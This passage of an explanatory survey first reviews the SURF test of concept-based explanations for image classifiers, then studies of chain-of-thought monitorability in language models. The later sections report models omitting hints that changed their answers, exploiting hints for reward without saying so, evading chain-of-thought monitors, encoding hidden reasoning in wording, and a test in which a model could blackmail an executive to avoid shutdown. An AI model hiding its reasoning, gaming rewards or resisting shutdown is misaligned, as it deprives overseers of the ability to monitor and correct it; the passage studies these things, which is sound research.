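| Random importances | 9.0%, 0.865 | 100%, 0 | 97.5%, 0.862 |
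| Fully random | 97.6%, 0.125 | 3.3%, 0.882 | 1.3%, 0.883 |

ConceptSHAP's measure gets the order backwards, and ICE's can't detect wrong importances because it never uses them. Only SURF passes.

The 9.0% is probably due to poor training, since ConceptSHAP's surrogate could have matched the model exactly. It receives one concept score at a time and only has to multiply it by a fixed vector $u$ with $w_i\cdot u = \lVert w_i\rVert$ for every class. Such a vector exists whenever the 101 weight vectors are linearly independent, which is almost certain in 2,048 dimensions. A small neural network can easily do this multiplication, but training didn't find the solution, which is a good argument for surrogates that need no training.

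In SURF's test of random importances, the surrogate still chose the right class 97.5% of the time, but its probability error was almost as high as for a fully random explanation. Much of that error may come from the wrong scale, as in the second row of the bedroom example. Kumar and Ahuja report a relative error of 0.83 for the logit of the correct class, which suggests that this logit shrank to about a sixth of its proper size. The true importances were evidently much larger than 1. Shuffling them between classes would have separated the effect of the wrong scale from the effect of giving concepts the wrong importances.

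### Seven discovery methods compared

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to evaluate seven methods that discover their own concepts. CDISCO finds directions with a standard matrix decomposition, and HU-MCD is a version of MCD that works with image segments. Each method had five concepts per class, except the sparse autoencoder, which shared 505 units among all 101 classes, with five active at a time. The last row repeats SURF's result for the fully random explanation, for comparison.

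| Method | Logit error | Probability error | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| Fully random | 3.17 | 0.883 | 1.3% |

The sparse autoencoder did best, but its surrogate still put about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. ICE almost always predicted the same class as the model, yet its probability error was 0.628. Four of the seven methods had a larger logit error than the random explanation. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful.

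The supplement to the paper repeats the comparison on two other networks. The autoencoder again had the lowest errors, but its probability error was higher on a VGG11 (0.567) than on an InceptionV3 (0.226). For a network that predicts facial attributes, MCD matched 96.6% of the network's answers and the autoencoder matched 81.9%. For a vision transformer that estimates people's ages, only the autoencoder and CDISCO could be tested. The autoencoder's surrogate differed from the network by 3.67 years on average, and CDISCO's by 32.6 years. The network's own estimates were off by 5.14 years.

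Kumar and Ahuja give two reasons for the poor results. The first is that most of the methods learn the concepts for a class only from images of that class. To compute the "chair" logit for a photograph of a dog, the surrogate has to apply concepts learned only from chairs, which may respond arbitrarily to dogs. The second is that the concepts don't preserve enough of the activations. MCD and HU-MCD have the first problem too, but they do better because each of their concepts can use several directions and so preserve more of the activations.

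The other reason is that most of the methods don't aim to reproduce the logits. ICE, MCD and HU-MCD can account for a logit in full, but only by including a remainder that they can't show as a concept. If a logit of 9 consists of 5 from named concepts and 4 from the remainder, the reader sees only the 5. Kumar and Ahuja set the remainder to zero for MCD and HU-MCD.

A third reason may be how the methods define importance. SURF uses importances as multipliers, but not every method's importances were designed for that. Kumar and Ahuja took ICE's importances from TCAV, which ignores the size of a concept's effect. CRAFT's importances measure how strongly the output varies with a concept, regardless of direction. For MCD, Kumar and Ahuja computed $w_i\cdot v$, which is the multiplier a weighted sum needs.

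On facial attributes, CRAFT's surrogate matched only 19.6% of the network's yes/no answers, far worse than a coin toss. This may be because its concept scores and importances are never negative, so it can hardly produce the negative logits that mean "absent". Most attributes are absent from a typical face, so a surrogate that nearly always answers "present" would score about this badly. The low score is fair, because readers can't compute the output from such importances. But the concepts themselves could still be useful if the fault lies in the importances.

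### Do more concepts help?

Adding concepts to an explanation does not always make it match the model better, even though one would expect it to. Kumar and Ahuja tested this by running the methods with increasing numbers of concepts. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily, and both soon levelled off. The autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. For CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE, at least one of the two errors hardly improved or got worse. One would also expect more concepts to make an explanation harder to read, but the test did not measure readability.

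The trade-off therefore exists only for methods that can use the extra concepts. If a method scales importances badly, each additional concept can add another error to the sum. Earlier papers chose the number of concepts rather arbitrarily (10 for ICE, 25 for CRAFT and ACE), and Kumar and Ahuja suggest choosing the point where the curve levels off. This is sensible, but the curve may level off while the error is still large, or at more concepts than people can keep track of. In the study with 32 concepts, people missed many of them.

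The HU-MCD paper claimed, based on a deletion test, that HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD. In the experiment with SURF, this held only for small numbers of concepts.

### What SURF leaves out

SURF covers only the final linear layer, as Kumar and Ahuja acknowledge. In earlier layers, the relationship between concepts and logits isn't linear, so a weighted sum can't represent it. The final layer also needs explaining least, since anyone can inspect its weights. A perfect score would mean that the explanation translated the layer's arithmetic into concepts without changing the result, but it wouldn't show how the backbone detects a concept such as a wheel.

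The measure penalizes methods built to explain one class at a time. On the object photographs, 100 of the 101 logits belong to classes other than the predicted one, so they dominate the logit error. Someone who used CRAFT to find out why pictures of chairs get the label "chair" may not care that its chair concepts give meaningless results for dogs. But explaining why the network chose "chair" over "dog" requires both logits to be right. Reporting the error for each class on its own images, alongside the overall error, would show which kind of question a method can be used to answer.

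A low error also doesn't mean anyone can understand the concepts. In Kumar and Ahuja's own check, the perfect explanation's only concept for "chair" is the direction in which the head measures chairs, so it amounts to saying that the network answered "chair" because the picture scored highly for "chair". Kumar and Ahuja recommend combining SURF with a separate analysis of interpretability.

### Tests with known answers

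Another approach is to use models or data where the right explanation is known in advance. *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques* (2023) favours synthetic datasets of this kind because deletion-based measures produce unnatural inputs. However, the network may have learned a different rule from the one behind the data, as the red triangles example showed.

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, avoided this problem by using decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of yes/no questions. Anyone can follow these questions to see exactly which pixels a tree used. The researchers trained the trees on images of simple shapes and applied four measures based on altering the input. All four gave the explanations inaccurate scores, and even the best was 30% away from the correct value.

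The result is worrying, but calling these explanations perfect slightly overstates their accuracy. Following the tree's questions shows which pixels it used, but not how much each one contributed. The researchers assigned importances using a quantity from the tree's training. Changing a pixel can send an image down a different branch, and the change in output need not be proportional to that quantity. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from how the importances were assigned.

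Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 directions active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder they tested explained about 71% of the variance. But one type, TopK, recovered only 43% of the directions, and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while a closely related design recovered 3 of the 3,200 and still explained about two thirds of the variance.

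These tests measure whether a method finds the right concepts, while SURF measures whether the concepts and their importances together lead to the right output. An autoencoder could miss most of the true directions and still get a low SURF error if the common directions it finds account for most of the logits. It could also find every direction and get a high error because the importances assigned to them are wrong. SURF's advantage is that it works on real networks, where nobody has a list of the true concepts. But its ranking of the seven methods can't show whether the autoencoder's units are the features the network uses. Neither can a similar result on Elements, where heads trained on the wrong concepts still got almost every class right.

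## Do explanations that language models write in words have the same limits?

With an image classifier, someone has to name the concepts before or after the explanation method runs. A language model can supply its own words, because many current models write a passage of text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Asked what a shirt cost before a 20% discount reduced its price to £40, a model might write "80% of the price is 40, so the price is 40/0.8 = 50" and then answer "£50". Anyone can read this text as an explanation of the answer. It is written in ordinary language, which has a much richer vocabulary than any list of concepts.

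People first got models to write out their reasoning by asking them to think out loud. Newer systems, called reasoning models, learn to do this through reinforcement learning, which rewards them mainly for good final answers. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) compare the reasoning text to activations, because training shapes both only through what they contribute to the answer. They want a second program to read the text and flag signs of misbehaviour, but they don't claim that the text is a complete record of how the model reached its answer.

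### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

Their main argument is based on the architecture of transformers, the usual kind of language model. A transformer processes text as tokens and sends each token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use what the layer below computed for that token and all earlier ones, so information moves up the stack and forward through the text, but never back down. A result from the top layer can reach the bottom one only if the model writes a token, which it then reads as new input.

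Suppose a calculation consists of steps that each need the result of the previous one, and each step takes one layer. With $L$ layers and $T$ written tokens before the answer,

$$\text{longest chain of steps} \le L\,(T+1).$$

A model with 60 layers can do at most 60 sequential steps if it answers immediately, however long the question is. After writing 100 tokens, it can do about 6,000. A chain of more than 60 steps must therefore pass through the text at some point.

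The argument shows that the text carries something the model needs, but not that people can understand the text. Korbak and colleagues think people usually can, because models first learn from human writing and tend to use words in the usual way. They also note that the text might include the harmless part of the reasoning but not the incriminating part. The architecture allows this because later tokens can draw on the activations of earlier ones, including information that never appears in words.

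Researchers have experimented with models that can reason in vectors without writing anything down. Such a model passes a list of numbers back to its earlier layers, or runs the same layers several times, instead of choosing a word. A vector of several thousand numbers can convey far more than one token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000, which conveys at most 17 bits. Korbak and colleagues warn that these models might not need to put any of their reasoning into words, even if nothing in their training discourages them from doing so.

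The argument also doesn't cover computations short enough to fit into the stack. A model may still write out its reasoning for these, but only because its training made that likely. What counts as short also changes with newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the company's newest flagship model, released in September 2026, could do many more tasks than earlier models with written reasoning switched off. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggested that the length of task it can manage this way, measured by how long the task takes a person, may have grown about tenfold.

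### Does the text mention what changed the answer?

Researchers can test whether a chain of thought leaves something out by adding a known influence to the prompt and checking whether the text mentions it. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 by putting misleading cues into prompts, such as an answer that an expert had supposedly suggested. The cues changed the models' answers, but the written explanations didn't mention them.

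Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the model's answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so in their texts less than 2% of the time.

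Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. A hint counted as influential if the answer changed to that option. The five hints that added text to the question changed 10,276 answers in total. Young assessed the chains of thought with two methods. The first searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to three language models. The second asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the reasoning depended on the hint.

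| Hint | Changed answers | Acknowledged (keywords first) | Acknowledged (single judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option before | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this option | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The grading system expects this option | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

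The gap for the professor is probably large because a text can mention the professor and then reach the same option for reasons that look independent. Keyword matching counts this as an acknowledgement, but a judge looking for dependence may not. The choice of method also changes how models rank. Qwen3.5-27B came first with keywords (98.9%) and seventh with the single judge (68.3%).

The single judge's scores for the models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure. Young attributes this to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare, and a higher one for a newer model is evidence of progress only if the hints and the judge are the same.

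Some answers may also have changed by chance, leaving no influence to report. Young's sixth hint only moved the wrong option to the top of the list, and just 186 answers changed to it. If chance accounts for that many changes with every hint, the effect on the acknowledgment rate is largest for the hint about the model's own earlier choice. Excluding 186 unacknowledged cases from that hint's 650 would raise the rate from 35.5% to about 50%, so about half of the real influences would still go unmentioned.

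Readers who see only the final answer learn much less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which hints had changed the answers of 12 such models. In 55.4% of these cases, the chain of thought mentioned the hint but the final answer did not. In 11.8%, neither mentioned it.

Omissions also occur without artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined solutions that presented clearly illogical steps as valid. Each model then rated its own solutions in a separate conversation, to test whether it could recognise these steps as illogical. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, flagged all 13 of its confirmed cases, but also 40 of its 56 other solutions. Flagging solutions at that rate regardless of content would catch all 13 about 1% of the time, so the model probably did recognise something, but its ratings are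 a poor guide to any single solution.

A model's activations can reveal what influenced its answer at least as well as its written reasoning does. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), who trained simple classifiers on activations to predict whether a model would use a hint. The classifiers did as well as a language model that read the whole chain of thought when they were applied before the reasoning began, and better when applied after it ended. However, they were trained to detect one known influence, while a person reading the text can notice influences that nobody suspected.

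### Training changes what gets written

How much of a model's reasoning appears in its text depends on training, much as the concept weight $\lambda$ determines how much a bottleneck model's concepts matter. Korbak and colleagues list several ways training could make the text less informative. Rewarding only the final answer does not encourage readable text. Rewarding short text may remove steps that a reader needs, and rewarding text that looks good may make it a less accurate record of the actual reasoning. Even a reward applied only to the final answer can affect the chain of thought, because the same weights produce both.

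Two properties of the text are fairly easy to track. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a language model rate legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). Text can score high on both without being faithful, for example when a model picks the professor's option and then writes a complete derivation of it.

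OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's chain of thought is less useful to monitors than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's chain of thought is less likely to include evidence of misbehaviour, and Astra is better at controlling what it writes there. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. It also found Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, so there may be less misbehaviour for monitors to catch.

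These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. But the system card also reports a decline in tests without such instructions, mainly because Astra tends to write shorter chains of thought and more often writes almost none. Among longer chains of thought of equal length, the difference between the two models mostly disappeared. It remained in a few tests, including one on health questions. There, the researchers' change to the question shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification. Astra's final answers, however, acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did.

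OpenAI hasn't established why Astra's control over its chain of thought increased. The increase came largely during reinforcement learning, and it correlates with the ability to do tasks without written reasoning. OpenAI doesn't think changes in architecture are responsible, and it is fairly confident that it didn't apply significant direct rewards to the chain of thought. If it is right about the rewards, avoiding them may not be enough to keep the chain of thought informative.

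Young's results also suggest that training matters more than size. QwQ-32B acknowledged 56.3% of the influential hints and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think acknowledged 81.0%, though both have 32 billion parameters. But the models differed in many ways, so we can't tell from this comparison which part of their training caused the gap.

### What a model can put into words

A chain of thought might omit an influence that the model could have mentioned, or one that it has no way of putting into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied this distinction in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for directions in a model's activations that make the model more likely to produce a particular word, either immediately or later in the text.

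Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the activations at layer $\ell$ for token $t$. A small change to them affects the final layer for this token and every later token $t'$. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this effect over token positions and a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{score of word } w = u_w \cdot J_\ell\, h_{\ell,t} .$$

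Here $u_w$ contains the weights the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for $w$ (the formula leaves out a rescaling step). Averaging removes effects specific to a single prompt. This gives a direction for every token in the model's vocabulary. Each direction is somewhat like a concept activation vector, but its label comes from its effect on the output rather than from a set of example images.

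At any point, about 25 of these directions were noticeably active. Together they never accounted for more than 10% of the variance of the activations, yet they had a large influence on the model's output. In one test, the model chose an item from a category, such as a sport, and then named it. The researchers split the representation of each item into a part made of word directions and a remainder. They then replaced one part or the other with the corresponding part for another item, scaling both changes to the same size. Replacing the word-direction part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for replacing the remainder.

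The method partly guarantees that result, because it selects directions for their effect on words. A more informative test uses questions with an intermediate step that the model doesn't write out. To answer "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?", a model must first identify the animal as a spider. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "spider" direction with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 90 such questions, replacing only the part made of word directions gave the expected new answer in 61% of trials, while replacing the remainder gave it in 28%. The latter figure fell to 6% when they held the relevant word directions constant.

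Other tasks did not depend on these directions. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and asked it to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in that language, or continue the text. Replacing the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one changed the language it named, and changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish. In another test, the model broke lines of text at about the right width, although no number appeared among its active word directions. When the researchers asked for the number of characters in a line, numbers appeared and the model answered correctly.

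The line-breaking test suggests that asking a model to explain itself afterwards can lead it to convert information into a form it can report, even though it used the information in another form during the original task. An explanation such as "I broke the line because it had 46 characters" might therefore be accurate about the line but misdescribe the computation. A chain of thought is unlikely to mention such routine processing.

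Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest word directions across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. This hardly affected performance on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification, but accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell to almost zero when the range was widest. On school mathematics problems, the removal did much less harm when the model could write out its steps. This fits Korbak and colleagues' argument, since a model that writes down an intermediate result doesn't have to keep it in its activations.

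The reasons a model writes down do sometimes influence its behaviour. In one test, a model could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. In 71% of runs, it wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test, and it never attempted blackmail. After the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it called the scenario a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 7%. Recognising the test was probably one reason for the good behaviour, but not the main one, because the model still didn't attempt blackmail in most runs.

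Much of the remaining 90% or more of the variance seems to concern grammar and other bookkeeping, and variance measures size rather than influence, so this figure isn't a measure of how much of its reasoning a model can't express. The method also has a fixed vocabulary. It assigns directions to single tokens, so it can miss a concept that takes several tokens to write. Gurnee and colleagues expect it to find only part of what the model can put into words, and they tested it only on Claude models.

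### How far the comparison with image classifiers goes

A chain of thought is most like the hybrid bottleneck model that had extra units outside its concepts. The answer can depend on the text, on activations that bypass it, or on both. The bypass doesn't have enough layers to complete a long calculation, but it can complete a short one without the text, in which case the text may describe a computation the model never performed.

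Sentences can leak information much as concept bottlenecks do. A bottleneck unit labelled "conical beak" can carry information about the species, and similarly a sentence can carry information that a reader wouldn't find in it. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that language models can encode reasoning this way. Rounding each concept to 0 or 1, the hard bottleneck's remedy for leakage, doesn't help here because tokens are already discrete. A model can choose among so many wordings that its choice can convey a message.

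Vocabulary limits these explanations much less. A model can write about a hospital tag that nobody anticipated, whereas TCAV could only detect the tag if someone had put it on the list of concepts. Language can also describe an unfamiliar pattern by combining familiar words. It still has gaps, so some researchers want to coin words for machine concepts, and others search activations with sparse autoencoders. But a chain of thought, unlike a bottleneck model's concept predictions, doesn't have to give a value for every concept. If it doesn't mention the tag, we can't tell whether the tag had no effect or the model used it without saying so.

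Faithfulness is also harder to measure for explanations written in words. One can add up a weighted list of concepts and compare the total with the model's output. A chain of thought has no weights, so a person or another language model has to work out what answer it implies, and may fill in missing steps. If that answer matched the model's, the match would show that the text supports the answer, but it would not show that the model used the text's reasoning to reach it.

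Researchers can instead edit the text and check whether the answer changes, which resembles correcting a concept in a bottleneck model. Young reports that Lanham and colleagues (2023) did this with Claude models by cutting the reasoning short, paraphrasing it and inserting mistakes. How much the answer depended on the text varied considerably between tasks. If a model gives the right answer despite an inserted mistake, it may have ignored the text, or used it and corrected the mistake.
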